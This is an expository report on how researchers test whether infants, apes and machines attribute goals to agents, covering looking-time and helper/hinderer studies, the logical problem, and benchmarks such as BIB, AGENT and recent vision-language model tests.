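An infant who had only associated the two circles would have had no reason to find the jump more surprising, since the small circle reached the large one either way. An infant who expected the small circle to repeat its last movement would have looked longer at the straight path. Gergely and colleagues argue that attributing a goal to an agent requires expecting the agent to reach it in the most rational way in a new situation. An observer with a goal variable would form this expectation.

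The rule "it goes straight unless something is in the way" also fits both groups, without including a destination. To rule it out, an experimenter could move the large circle as well as removing the barrier. The small circle should keep its old heading if it follows the rule, but turn if its goal is to reach the large circle.

An infant who expects the turn may not be thinking about desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), by members of the same group, illustrates this with two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." The first refers to the action's outcome and the surroundings, but not to a mental state. The group argues that infants begin with such explanations and later extend them to mental states. An observer that explains actions only in the first way still represents a goal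 as defined here, an outcome the agent tends to bring about. An evaluator would need further tests to claim that the observer also attributes desires or beliefs to the agent.

### Hiding the outcome

In the studies by Woodward and by Gergely and colleagues, infants had seen the agent succeed. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether toddlers could work out a goal they had never seen anyone achieve. He built five unfamiliar toys, including a dumbbell that came apart and a box with a buzzer that the child could sound with a stick. He divided forty 18-month-olds into four groups of ten.

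One group saw him perform each act successfully three times. Another saw three failed attempts, in which his hand slipped off the dumbbell or the stick missed the button, each time in a different direction. In a third group, he handled the toys for just as long without trying to do anything in particular. The last group saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy, for a total of 50 trials per group.

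| What the toddlers saw | Trials in which they performed the act |
|---|---|
| Three successful acts | 38 of 50 |
| Three failed attempts | 40 of 50 |
| Handling without an attempt | 10 of 50 |
| No demonstration | 12 of 50 |

The two control groups show that neither what the toys themselves suggested nor watching an adult handle them was enough to explain the result. The children were also willing to copy meaningless movements. In the group that saw only handling, nine out of ten copied at least one of Meltzoff's arbitrary movements, compared with two of the 30 other children.

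The failed attempts could still have shown the toddlers what movement to make, since opening the dumbbell mostly requires pulling outward on it. So Meltzoff built a machine with pincers that pulled on the dumbbell and slipped off just as the hands had. In a test of 60 new toddlers, 60% of those who watched a person fail then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with only 10% of those who watched the machine. Both groups watched closely, and no child fussed.

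This is good evidence that the movement alone didn't produce the effect, but weaker evidence about why the person made a difference, because children may learn more from people in general. Meltzoff also left open whether 18-month-olds think of mental states as causes of behavior. For an evaluation, the most useful feature of his method is that the child had never seen the right answer, so an observer that can only continue a familiar sequence would repeat the slip.

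### Unwilling or unable

In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004), Call, Hare and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees distinguish a person who won't give them food from one who can't. The person regularly passed fruit through a hole in a clear panel, but on some trials the fruit never arrived. On unwilling trials, the person teased the chimpanzee with the fruit, ate it or just stared at it. On unable trials, the person might clumsily drop the fruit or try to force it through a hole that was too small.

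Tomasello, one of the researchers, explains that they matched each of the three unwilling actions with two unable ones, in which the food moved in much the same way and the person looked at the same things. The unwilling actions looked quite different from one another. A chimpanzee that relied on appearances should therefore react to teasing much as it does to clumsiness, while one that relied on the person's goal should react to teasing as it does to seeing the food eaten.

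Chimpanzees left earlier and produced more behaviors, such as begging, when the person was unwilling rather than unable. Tomasello concludes that they responded to the person's goal, however the person expressed it. But in the detailed comparisons reported by Völter and colleagues, neither measure separated teasing from both kinds of inability, a blocked hole and clumsiness. The chimpanzees begged and protested significantly more during teasing than when the hole was blocked, but not significantly more than when the person was clumsy. They left significantly sooner during teasing than when the person was clumsy, but not significantly sooner than when the hole was blocked. With only 12 animals, the study could easily have missed real differences, but these comparisons don't establish them.

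Völter and colleagues ran the test on 96 pet dogs in two experiments whose methods and predictions they had registered in advance. Dogs spent more time away from the experimenter, and more time sitting or lying down, when she teased them with food than when she clumsily dropped it. The researchers caution that dogs may have learned at home that they often get food that is dropped but not food that is snatched away. If the dogs had recognized that one person was unwilling to feed them, they might also have avoided her afterwards. When they could choose between the two experimenters in the second experiment, they showed no preference, approaching the clumsy one first 47% of the time.

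A stricter design keeps the movement identical and changes only what came before it. In an experiment that Tomasello describes, chimpanzees had previously received food at a second bucket a few meters away. When the experimenter stood up and turned toward it, the chimpanzees rushed there ahead of him. But if a walkie-talkie had just sounded in that direction, or someone had thrown him a clipboard that fell short, they stayed where they were for longer. A rule about the movement alone can't explain this difference, so a critic would need one that includes the context, such as "people go to whatever has just made a noise".

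### The dispute over helpers and hinderers

A dispute about whether infants prefer helpful characters shows how hard it can be to identify the cue they are responding to. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a puppet show with wooden shapes that had large plastic eyes. A "climber" tried twice to get up a steep hill and failed. On its third attempt, either a "helper" pushed it up from below or a "hinderer" pushed it down from above. When the infants could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer, nearly all chose the helper.

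To test whether infants simply like whatever moves things upward, the researchers repeated the show with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. Infants no longer preferred the character that pushed it up. The researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*, noticed that the climber in the videos bounced up and down after the helper pushed it to the top, but not after the hinderer pushed it down. Infants might simply have liked the character that appeared with the bouncing. The researchers rebuilt the show and varied when the climber bounced, with 16 ten-month-olds in each condition.

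| When the climber bounced | Choice if infants prefer helping | Choice if infants prefer bouncing | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| After being helped | Helper | Helper | 12 of 16 |
| After being hindered | Helper | Hinderer | 4 of 16 |
| Both times | Helper | No preference | 8 of 16 |

The original study used only the version in the top row, which is an agreement trial for the two explanations. Both new versions are conflict trials, and the bouncing rule fit the results better in both. The samples were small, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction. But the contrast between the first two rows is fairly strong, since a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

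Scarf and colleagues also suggested that infants dislike collisions, which happen whenever one character pushes another. When the researchers removed the bouncing, seven of eight infants chose a neutral character, which never touched the climber, instead of the helper.

Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the new version had obscured the climber's goal. The original climber's eyes pointed up the hill throughout, but the new climber's pupils were loose, so it often looked downhill. The new climber also moved up and down at the same speed, while the original had slowed down as if struggling against gravity. Between the helper's pushes, the new climber kept rising as though it didn't need help.

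She then tested 24 infants on each set of videos, both of which showed bouncing after the help. If bouncing determined the infants' choices, both groups should have preferred the helper, but 20 of 24 chose the helper after the original videos and only 9 of 24 after the new ones. This counts against the idea that bouncing alone explains the choices, but it doesn't show which other difference mattered. The helper in the new videos was also always a red triangle, because only one version of those videos was available.

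In another experiment, Hamlin made new videos that separated two cues, gaze and bouncing. In one, the climber looked uphill but didn't bounce, and in the other, it bounced but its gaze wasn't fixed uphill. She reports that the infants' choices supported the social explanation. But gaze is also a visible cue, so infants might prefer whoever moves the climber in the direction its eyes point, without thinking the climber wants anything.

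Two later attempts to reproduce the preference itself did not find it. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. In 2024, researchers from 37 laboratories on five continents reported a much larger replication attempt, *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. In the social condition, 49.34% preferred the helper. In the condition with an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up. If about half of the included infants were in each condition, the 95% range for the social condition is roughly 44% to 55%, well below the preference in the original study.

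The replication is strong evidence that this procedure doesn't reveal a preference for helpers. It doesn't show that infants missed the climber's goal, since an infant could recognize the goal and not care who helped. Other procedures may give different results. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference in a scene involving a ball, measured by looking rather than reaching. The paper suggests that the ball scene may produce a larger effect and that looking may be a less noisy measure.

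### The logical problem

In the early 2000s, Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raised a difficulty with research on chimpanzees, known as the *logical problem*. An animal can't observe a mental state directly, so it has to infer the state from something visible, such as where someone's eyes are pointing, and then use it to predict an action. But an animal could also learn a rule that predicts the action from the visible facts without inferring a mental state.

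Let *x* stand for everything visible, *m* for the mental state and *a* for the action that follows. An animal that reads minds computes

m = f(x), then a = g(m)

An animal that reads only behavior can use the combined rule a = g(f(x)), which gives the same prediction for every possible *x* as inferring a mental state and then predicting the action from it. An experimenter who varies only what is visible will therefore never find a case where the two methods disagree. The same problem applies to goals. An infant has to infer that a person wants the bear from the person's earlier reaches and the bear's present position, and a rule could predict the next reach directly from those facts.

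In food-competition experiments that Tomasello reviews, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee faced each other across a room with two pieces of food. The dominant one takes any food it can see. When a barrier hid one piece from the dominant, the subordinate usually went for that piece. To check whether the subordinate was reacting to the dominant's movements, the researchers gave it a head start and, in one version, lowered the dominant's door so that the subordinate couldn't see the dominant while choosing. The subordinate still preferred the hidden piece, but this preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent.

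These controls exclude several simple rules, but not "dominants take food that has a clear line to their eyes". In later experiments, subordinates also avoided food that the dominant had watched someone hide, even when a barrier now concealed it. Critics suggested the "evil eye" hypothesis, that subordinates avoid any food the dominant has ever looked at. To test this, researchers had a chimpanzee and a competitor take turns choosing among buckets. The chimpanzee avoided the bucket that the competitor had seen someone fill, but only if the competitor had already taken a turn and so had probably emptied it. This result rules out the evil eye hypothesis, but a longer rule, such as "competitors take food they were facing when someone hid it", could still explain it.

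### The goggles test

In 1998, Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to test whether a chimpanzee understands that others can see or only responds to surface cues. The chimpanzee would first try on two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that look the same from the outside except for the color of their rims. It would then meet people wearing the goggles. Nothing about how the people look or behave would show who can see, and the chimpanzee would never have watched anyone act while wearing either pair. It could tell who can see only by remembering which pair it could see through and applying that to someone else.

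Atsushi Senju and colleagues tested 18-month-olds in 2011. Some infants played with an opaque blindfold, and others with a trick blindfold that looked the same but let them see. All of them then watched a person wear the blindfold while a puppet removed a toy from its hiding place. Only infants who had tried the opaque blindfold looked ahead to the place where the person would mistakenly search. Both groups watched the same scene, so a rule learned from watching other people would have given both the same expectation.

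Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a similar result for great apes in 2019. Each ape first explored one of two barriers that looked the same from a distance, but up close one was opaque and the other was see-through. The apes then watched a video in which a person stood behind such a barrier while an object moved. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look where the person would wrongly expect the object to be.

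In an experiment by Karg and colleagues, which Tomasello considers particularly important, chimpanzees had to infer from their own experience what a human competitor could see, and then act on it. They first learned that one box had a screen lid, which they could see through from directly in front, and that another had an opaque lid. The researchers then turned the boxes so that both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzees, who could still see the food through holes underneath. The competitor looked at the boxes from the original angle. The chimpanzees preferred the food in the box with the opaque lid, which the competitor couldn't see into. Chimpanzees didn't use their experience this way in a companion experiment that measured only whether they followed a person's gaze.

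The philosopher Robert Lurz has objected that even the goggles test doesn't solve the logical problem. A chimpanzee wearing opaque goggles might learn that they break the line between its eyes and an object, and that it can't find or grab things without such a line. It could then apply this rule to another animal and predict its behavior correctly without any idea of seeing. But this rule is much more abstract than "avoid food the dominant faced", and the chimpanzee has to extend it from its own failures to someone else's. At some point, a system that uses such a rule is doing much of what we mean by understanding that someone can't see.

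Senju's and Kano's teams recorded where subjects looked, which raises another objection. Tomasello notes that such tests are controversial because subjects don't have to do anything with what they supposedly know. He adds that great apes have consistently failed tests that required them to respond to someone's false belief with an action. Researchers including Victoria Southgate, a member of Senju's team, also failed to reproduce the 2007 looking test that the blindfold study built on. The results with infants and apes are therefore encouraging but need replication.

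The goggles test is about seeing, but an evaluator could design a similar test about goals for a machine observer that can act. The observer first steers a robot and learns that purple floor tiles drain the robot's battery. It is then shown another robot that usually goes to the red block, with purple tiles now lying across the direct route. A second observer gets the same test after learning that purple tiles are harmless. Before the test, neither has seen another robot near purple tiles. If only the first observer predicts a detour, it has used a fact learned from its own experience to work out how another agent would pursue its goal.

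### When to stop adding controls

Critics can always propose a more complicated rule to explain a success, and defenders of the richer explanation complain that no experiment could satisfy these critics. If critics attribute every success to an undiscovered rule, the claim that infants or apes understand goals becomes untestable.

One reply is that the simple explanation must meet the same demands. Scarf and colleagues cite four guidelines that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke set out in 1998, in an exchange with Marshall Haith, who thought researchers were interpreting infants' behavior too richly. Spelke wrote that researchers should judge theories by evidence, treat no hypothesis as "guilty until proven innocent" and avoid viewing a study in isolation. She also wrote that anyone who attributes infants' performance to sensory or motor processes should provide evidence for those processes.

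The bouncing hypothesis met this standard in the hill experiment. It made the surprising prediction that infants would choose the hinderer if the climber bounced at the bottom, and they did. Scarf and colleagues were less strict about other studies. Hamlin's group had also reported that 8-month-olds preferred a character who hindered an antisocial puppet, which is hard to attribute to bouncing. Scarf's team replied that simple associations could explain this finding too, but deferred the full explanation. Until someone specifies and tests those associations, they are no reason to reject the finding.

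Andrew Whiten, a psychologist who studies primates, gave a different reply in the 1990s, based on how many connections an explanation needs. Suppose a chimpanzee responds in three ways to the nine actions in the experiment on unwilling and unable people. Linking every action directly to every response takes 9 × 3 = 27 connections. If the chimpanzee first classifies the person as willing or unwilling, it needs only 12, nine from the actions to that classification and three from the classification to the responses. The difference grows as experimenters add actions and responses.

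This argument supports some intermediate variable, but it doesn't show that the variable stands for a mental state. An observer would save as many connections with "about to hand over food" as with "wants to give me food". That ambiguity matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the observer represents an outcome.

In 1997, Tomasello and Josep Call concluded that there was no solid evidence that primates understood others' mental states. Call and Tomasello (2008) later summarized that view as holding that primates could predict many actions from past experience without understanding the goals behind them. Tomasello now describes a general consensus among researchers on animal cognition that great apes understand goals and perceptions. His argument is that studies using different methods support the same conclusion, and a critic would need a new rule to explain each result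 without it. This argument works only if the individual results are reliable, and many of the samples were small.

Defenders of the hypothesis that infants prefer helpers can also make it untestable. After each failure to find the preference, someone could point to the climber's eyes, the infants' ages or the choice between looking and reaching. Any of these might be the real reason, but if nobody has to name the conditions in advance, no result can count against the hypothesis. Both sides can guard against this by agreeing before the experiment on what each explanation predicts and how many subjects they need. The researchers in the 37 laboratories registered their plan in advance and used one standard procedure, which is why their result is so informative.

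### Rules for designing an evaluation

Some of these designs transfer to machines almost directly, as in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* draws six broader principles from the same kind of research.

**Anthropomorphic bias can make evaluators miss surface cues.** Mitchell gives the example of a monkey that appears to be smiling when its expression signals terror. In the hill show, the climber bounces as though it were happy. Anyone who sees joy in the bounce may overlook that this conspicuous movement occurs on only one kind of trial. An evaluator can catch such cues by describing each trial without words like "wants" or "tries" and then looking for differences between trials with different answers.

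**Researchers need to be skeptical of hypotheses, including their own, and to design controls for other strategies.** Mitchell's example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 found the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression. Infant researchers now guard against such cues by having parents close their eyes and by keeping the experimenter unaware of which puppet was the helper. For a machine, the equivalent is to generate the questions without access to the answers, so that their wording and order can't give the answers away.

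Evaluators can test new variations of each item. The strongest variations make the same goal look different and different goals look the same, as Call and colleagues tried to do. Evaluators can also balance the cues within each trial. In *Friend or Foe*, one actor comforted a girl and pushed a backpack, while the other pushed the girl and comforted the backpack. An infant who merely liked comforting gestures would have had no reason to prefer either actor, yet 10-month-olds more often chose a toy from the one who had comforted the girl.

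The logical problem limits what conflict trials can establish about how an observer reaches its answers. Where possible, an evaluator should add another kind of evidence, such as by giving the observer an experience that changes what a cue means or by examining its internal states.

**Competence can differ from performance.** Jean Piaget concluded that infants under about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for them. Many later researchers have argued that younger infants do know this but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. An observer of agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to understanding goals, such as misreading the grid. Asking it where the blocks and walls are before asking what the robot will do helps identify those failures.

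**Studying errors and publishing negative results.** Mitchell reports that one comparative psychologist lamented a bias against "killjoy" explanations, which replace an exciting interpretation with a dull one. She adds that AI researchers who offer such explanations risk being dismissed as deniers, and that repeated rounds of challenge and replication are rare in AI evaluation. Evaluators can make these rounds easier by releasing the code that generates their trials, so that a critic who suspects a cue can remove it and rerun the test. Hamlin could compare the two hill shows in the same laboratory because both teams had published their videos.

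## Infant-style tests applied to machines

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, adapted Woodward's swapped-toy test and Gergely's removed-barrier test into short animations that both infants and machines can watch. Each animation shows colored shapes on a ten-by-ten grid, viewed from above. One shape is the agent, and the rest are objects, barriers, or a key and a lock. None has a face, eyes or a voice, so the observer can use only movement and layout.

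### How BIB works

Each episode begins with eight familiarization trials. In the preference task, the agent always starts from the same cell and goes to the same one of two objects, say a blue one on the left instead of a red one on the right. The objects then swap places, and the observer sees two versions of a ninth trial. In the expected version, the agent goes right, to the blue object, and in the unexpected version it goes left, to the red one. The unexpected version looks more like the first eight trials, so an observer that relies on appearances should find it less surprising.

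At each step of a trial, the machine predicts the agent's next move or the next video frame. Its "surprise" at the trial is its largest prediction error on any step. It gets a pair right if its surprise is greater for the unexpected version, so guessing scores 50%. Gandhi and colleagues used the largest error because alternatives such as the average error consistently gave lower scores. Perhaps only a few steps reveal which object the agent is heading for, and averaging gives the errors on those steps too little weight.

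The other four groups of tasks use the same format:

- *Multi-agent*: either the familiar agent or a new one goes to the object that the familiar agent has been passing over. Only the familiar agent's choice should be surprising.
- *Inaccessible goal*: the agent goes to its less preferred object, either because barriers enclose the preferred one or for no visible reason.
- *Efficiency*: the agent takes a short route to an object or a needless detour. In one version, both outcomes show a detour, and it should be more surprising from an agent that has always been efficient than from one that never was.
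- *Instrumental action*: during familiarization, a green barrier encloses the object, and the agent fetches a key to remove it. At test, the barrier may be gone, standing somewhere harmless or still in the way.

The 28,000 training episodes all have expected endings, so a machine can't learn to recognize unexpected ones from labeled examples. The training data also present separately the skills that the tests combine. In 10,000 episodes, an agent crosses the grid to reach a single object. In another 10,000, it consistently chooses the same one of two objects right beside it. No training episode shows an agent crossing the grid to get the object it prefers. Similarly, the green barrier encloses the agent in training and the object at test.

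### The rules behind the baseline scores

Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks modeled on ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's moves. One pooled separate moments from the familiarization trials, and the other was recurrent, meaning it processed each trial in order. The third was also recurrent but predicted video frames. All three predicted held-out training episodes well. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each network got right.

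| Task | Pooled action model | Recurrent action model | Recurrent video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficiency: old path or short path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficiency: paths of equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Efficiency: efficient or inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
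| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental: harmless barrier | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Instrumental: barrier blocks the object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

These are small networks from 2021, so the scores are outdated. The patterns are still useful because a different simple rule explains each one.

The pooled model scores well below chance on the preference task. An observer that always expected the agent to return to the same place would get every pair wrong. An observer that expected this on about half of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 26%.

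The two recurrent models predicted a move to the closer object in about 70% of trials, although their overall scores look like guessing. The designers had controlled the distances so that the preferred object wasn't consistently closer or farther away. Suppose it is closer in half of the pairs. An observer that expects the closer object 70% of the time, whatever the agent prefers, gets 70% of those pairs right and 30% of the others, which averages to 50%. Balancing the distances kept this bias from raising the overall score, but also hid it. Separate scores for trials where the preferred object was closer and trials where it was farther away would have revealed it.

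On most of the efficiency trials, the rule "it takes the shortest route to the object" earns a nearly perfect score. The rule isn't trivial, since it includes a destination and still works when the barriers are rearranged, but there is only one object to go to, so the observer can ignore the familiarization trials and still know where the agent is heading. The video model scored 50.1% when it had to use those trials to tell an efficient agent from an inefficient one.

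An observer can also do well on the inaccessible-goal task without knowing what the agent prefers. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, suggest that the video model had learned only that agents go to objects and that barriers block them. Such a model predicts a move to the open object when barriers enclose the other one. When both are open, it divides its prediction between them and makes a larger error, which the test scores as correct.

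On the instrumental tasks, the models mostly predicted that the agent would go straight to the object. This is correct when there is no barrier but wrong when a barrier blocks the way, so their scores fall from 99% to between 47% and 63%.

Swapping in another agent's familiarization trials would reveal whether an observer succeeds without using those trials, because its predictions wouldn't change. Rabinowitz and colleagues made a similar swap with ToMnet's character summaries.

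### What infants expected

Stojnić and colleagues showed BIB's videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom and measured how long they looked at each ending. The main experiment included 58 infants, with 47 to 49 in each task. The researchers had registered their plan in advance.

| Task | Ending meant to be more surprising | Infants' looking time |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Agent goes to the other object, in the familiar place | Longer (p = 0.049) |
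| Efficient agent | Agent makes a detour it no longer needs | Longer (p = 0.008) |
| Inefficient agent | Agent goes on making needless detours | No clear difference (p = 0.12) |
| Multi-agent | Familiar agent, not a new one, goes to the other object | No clear difference (p = 0.07, in the opposite direction) |
| Inaccessible goal | Agent goes to the other object although it can reach its usual one | No difference (p = 0.89) |
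| Instrumental action | Agent fetches a key it doesn't need | No difference (p = 0.85) |

The preference result is only just significant, but a smaller experiment by the same team found the same effect, and both are consistent with Woodward's original study. The infants had one advantage, because the closer object could mislead only the machines. The two objects in the infants' preference videos were exactly the same distance from the agent, according to a preprint by Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues, also titled *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*. In the machines' full set, the distances sometimes differed slightly.

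On the last three tasks in the table, BIB's correct answers are the ones its designers expected from earlier research, but the infants they tested didn't respond as expected. A machine that scores 99% on the multi-agent task therefore matches the designers' expectations, but we can't say that it matches infants. The infants' responses may have had causes unrelated to goals. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appears in only one of the two endings, and infants may have looked at it because it was new. In the inaccessible-goal task, the barriers move between familiarization and test, and infants may have treated the result as a different place. In the remaining task, the key and lock were unfamiliar, and infants had no chance to handle them.

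The preprint reports one hint for the last explanation. The 21 infants whose looking time had halved during familiarization later looked longer when the agent fetched the useless key (7.1 seconds against 5.3). The other 27 did the opposite. The researchers thought of this comparison after seeing the data, so confirming it would take a new experiment.

Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently in a new environment. The evidence for this is weak. Infants didn't look significantly longer when such an agent made another detour. The conclusion rests partly on finding no significant difference between this task and the one with an efficient agent, but a real difference could easily go undetected in samples of this size.

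The researchers then compared infants with new versions of the three baseline models. They put looking times and prediction errors on a common scale and calculated the typical distance between infants and each model across the six tasks. The distances were 0.30, 0.32 and 0.49. A hypothetical observer that is always equally surprised by both endings was closer to the infants, at 0.14.

This measure of distance from the infants' scores also penalizes confidence. The infants' own preferences were weak, averaging about 0.14 from zero. An observer that scored 0.9 in the expected direction on every task would be at least 0.76 away from the infants, farther than any of the three models. The direction of the surprise is more informative. Infants expected the agent to follow the object, the pooled model predicted that it would return to the place, and the recurrent models made no clear prediction.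 The recurrent action model's result needs caution even here, because it had learned the training task with two objects much less well than the pooled model.

### Varying the effort an object costs

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a similar benchmark of 8,400 three-dimensional animations in which a ball, cone or cube crosses walls, ramps, platforms and gaps to reach an object. These scripted agents have a goal in the thin sense. The designers assign each one a preferred object, and it follows hand-written waypoints to that object wherever it is.

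The benchmark's main contribution is to vary how much effort it takes to reach each object. In the goal-preference trials, the agent first chooses one of two objects, and the observer then judges a new choice between them. There are four types of trial, depending on which object was harder to reach. The study compares people with two machine observers. ToMnet-G extends ToMnet with a network that represents each agent, object and obstacle separately. BIPaCK uses inverse planning with a physics simulator.

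| Effort at first | Effort at test | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 57% | 97% | 95% |
| Equal | Preferred object easier | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Preferred object harder | Equal | 67% | 100% | 92% |
| Preferred object harder | Preferred object easier | 100% | 100% | 97% |

ToMnet-G averaged 84%, but it was perfect on trials where "it goes to the easier object" gave the right answer and not much better than chance where that rule gave no answer. Shu and colleagues concluded that it was relying on this cue. The table also shows a gap in the design, since the preferred object is never the harder one to reach at test. A trial where it was harder to reach would put the rule in conflict with the agent's preference. The right answer would be clear if the agent had already crossed the same obstacle for that object while the other was easy to reach.

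The efficiency trials target other rules. An observer might learn that the agent jumps whenever a wall is in view, so some trials move the wall out of the way, lower it or put a door in it. Another might learn that the path closest to a straight line is always the right one, so some trials end with the agent passing through a solid wall. ToMnet-G got only 5% of these solid-wall trials right after training on all the other efficiency trials. It had apparently learned the straight-line rule, which worked on the trials it had trained on.

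In the cost-reward trials, the observer watches the agent pursue two objects separately. The agent crosses a medium obstacle for one object but gives up at a high one. For the other object, it crosses a low obstacle but gives up at a medium one. At test, both objects are present, and the agent should choose the first. The observer has never seen the agent choose between them, so it can't rely on remembering an earlier choice. It has to compare how hard the agent was willing to work for each object.

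When trained on every type of trial, ToMnet-G scored 90% overall and BIPaCK 96%, compared with 91% for individual people. When the researchers left one type of trial out of the training data and tested on that type, ToMnet-G fell to 65%, and to 48% on the cost-reward trials, while BIPaCK scored 94%. The results were similar when they left out a whole scenario. The first test alone would have suggested that ToMnet-G and BIPaCK were nearly equal.

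BIPaCK had little to learn, though, because its designers gave it a planner, a physics engine and the assumption that agents want objects. In the reported results, both observers also received the true positions and sizes of everything in the scene, so neither had to interpret the video.

### How much the Bayesian solution to BIB had built in

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues took the same approach to BIB in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022). Their observer, HBToM, scored 99.7% on preference, 99.2% on multi-agent, 99.7% on inaccessible goals, 98.5% on instrumental actions and 96.0% on efficiency.

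HBToM assumes that each agent has two lasting traits, which it learns over the eight familiarization trials. One is its preference among the objects. The other is its efficiency, the β of the noisily rational model. HBToM starts with no preference for either object, so if the agent's goal was clear in each of *n* earlier trials and was blue in *n*_blue of them,

P(next goal is blue) = (n_blue + 1) / (n + 2)

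After eight trips to blue, the result is 9/10. The calculation is almost the same as the one that predicts ToMnet's random agents, but it counts the objects an agent reached instead of the moves it made, so the prediction still applies when the layout changes. HBToM runs a route planner on the new grid to turn a goal into moves.

HBToM's surprise depends partly on how much the evidence changes the probabilities it assigns to the agent's possible goals. If the familiar agent goes to red, the probability that red is its goal rises from 10% to nearly 100%. For a new agent, which has no history, it rises from 50% to nearly 100%. The familiar agent's choice is therefore more surprising, as the multi-agent task requires. If barriers enclose the blue object, HBToM rules it out as a goal, so red is the only possibility and choosing it produces no surprise. HBToM also measures surprise at a change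 in the agent's efficiency and at moves it can't explain well. An ending counts as implausible if any one of the three measures is high.

The designers supplied most of the information and assumptions HBToM used. It read the position and identity of every shape from data files, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report similar results for a variant that worked from three-dimensional scenes. The designers also wrote the rules of the grid, including what keys and locks do. They decided that preferences belong to individual agents and that agents ignore what they can't reach, which are two of the things BIB was meant to test.

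HBToM also had examples that the neural networks lacked. Its designers generated 220 episodes similar to BIB's test episodes, including some with implausible endings, which were deliberately left out of BIB's training data. They used these episodes to weight the model's measures of surprise, and adjusted one of the weights by hand.

For the preference task, HBToM's most important design decision was to allow only objects as goals. The eight familiarization trials fit "it wants the blue object" and "it goes to the left" about equally well. Because HBToM excludes the second explanation, it can't make the pooled model's mistake, and its 99.7% result doesn't show that it compared the two. It would wrongly infer an object goal for the robot in the report's opening example, whose script is "step left until you touch a block".

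In BIB's training episodes, objects change places, so a machine can learn from them that agents stick to objects. Infants see no such episodes and must already assume this. The preference task therefore measures whether an observer has a sensible default assumption about agents' goals. To measure whether the observer can work out a particular agent's goal, an evaluator would add matched pairs of agents, one that follows the object and one that returns to the place.

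HBToM does have a goal variable, because its designers wrote one, and it infers each agent's preference and efficiency from only eight trials. Its score mainly shows that the assumptions its designers built in are sufficient for BIB. It is not evidence that a machine could learn those assumptions by watching.

### Learned models that did better

Two studies from 2023 suggest that a network can acquire at least some of them. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, trained a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of earlier frames are relevant to the current one, on BIB's own training data. It scored 82.1% on the preference task, where the best earlier network had scored 48%. The place rule would get those pairs wrong, so this is fair evidence that the model connected the agent with the object. The model still performed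 at chance on the multi-agent task, scoring 49.1%. In 28% of cases, its reconstruction of the video showed the familiar agent in place of the new one.

The transformer scored 92.6% on instrumental actions, but it had learned only when the key and the green barrier disappear, not what makes them disappear. Hein and Diepold examined its predicted frames and found that in them the key usually vanished on the first step, although the agent hadn't collected it. In the training episodes, the key is always right beside the agent. The model also often predicted that the barrier would disappear toward the end, whether or not anyone had used the key.

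These scores use the average error over a trial, because that measure worked better for this model on most tasks. Using the error at the worst-predicted step would have made the instrumental score 84.7%. Gandhi and colleagues had used the worst-predicted step because it worked better for their models. An evaluator should choose the measure of surprise before seeing the test results, or at least report scores for both measures.

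In *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023) introduced IRENE, a model that combines a transformer with a network representing the relations between agents and their surroundings. IRENE scored higher than any earlier model on three of BIB's five tasks. It could also connect preferences with specific agents, which the earlier networks had failed to do.

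### Vision-language models in 2026

All of these observers were built for grid worlds or simple animations. Vision-language models, which accept images and answer in words, are general-purpose. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on two tasks from psychology.

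The first is about what another person can see. Three blocks stand on a table, and a partition hides one of them from a "director" on the far side. The director says, for instance, "move the largest block to the right". If the largest block is hidden, the director must mean the larger of the other two. Always choosing the largest block in the picture gives the wrong answer in all twelve scenes.

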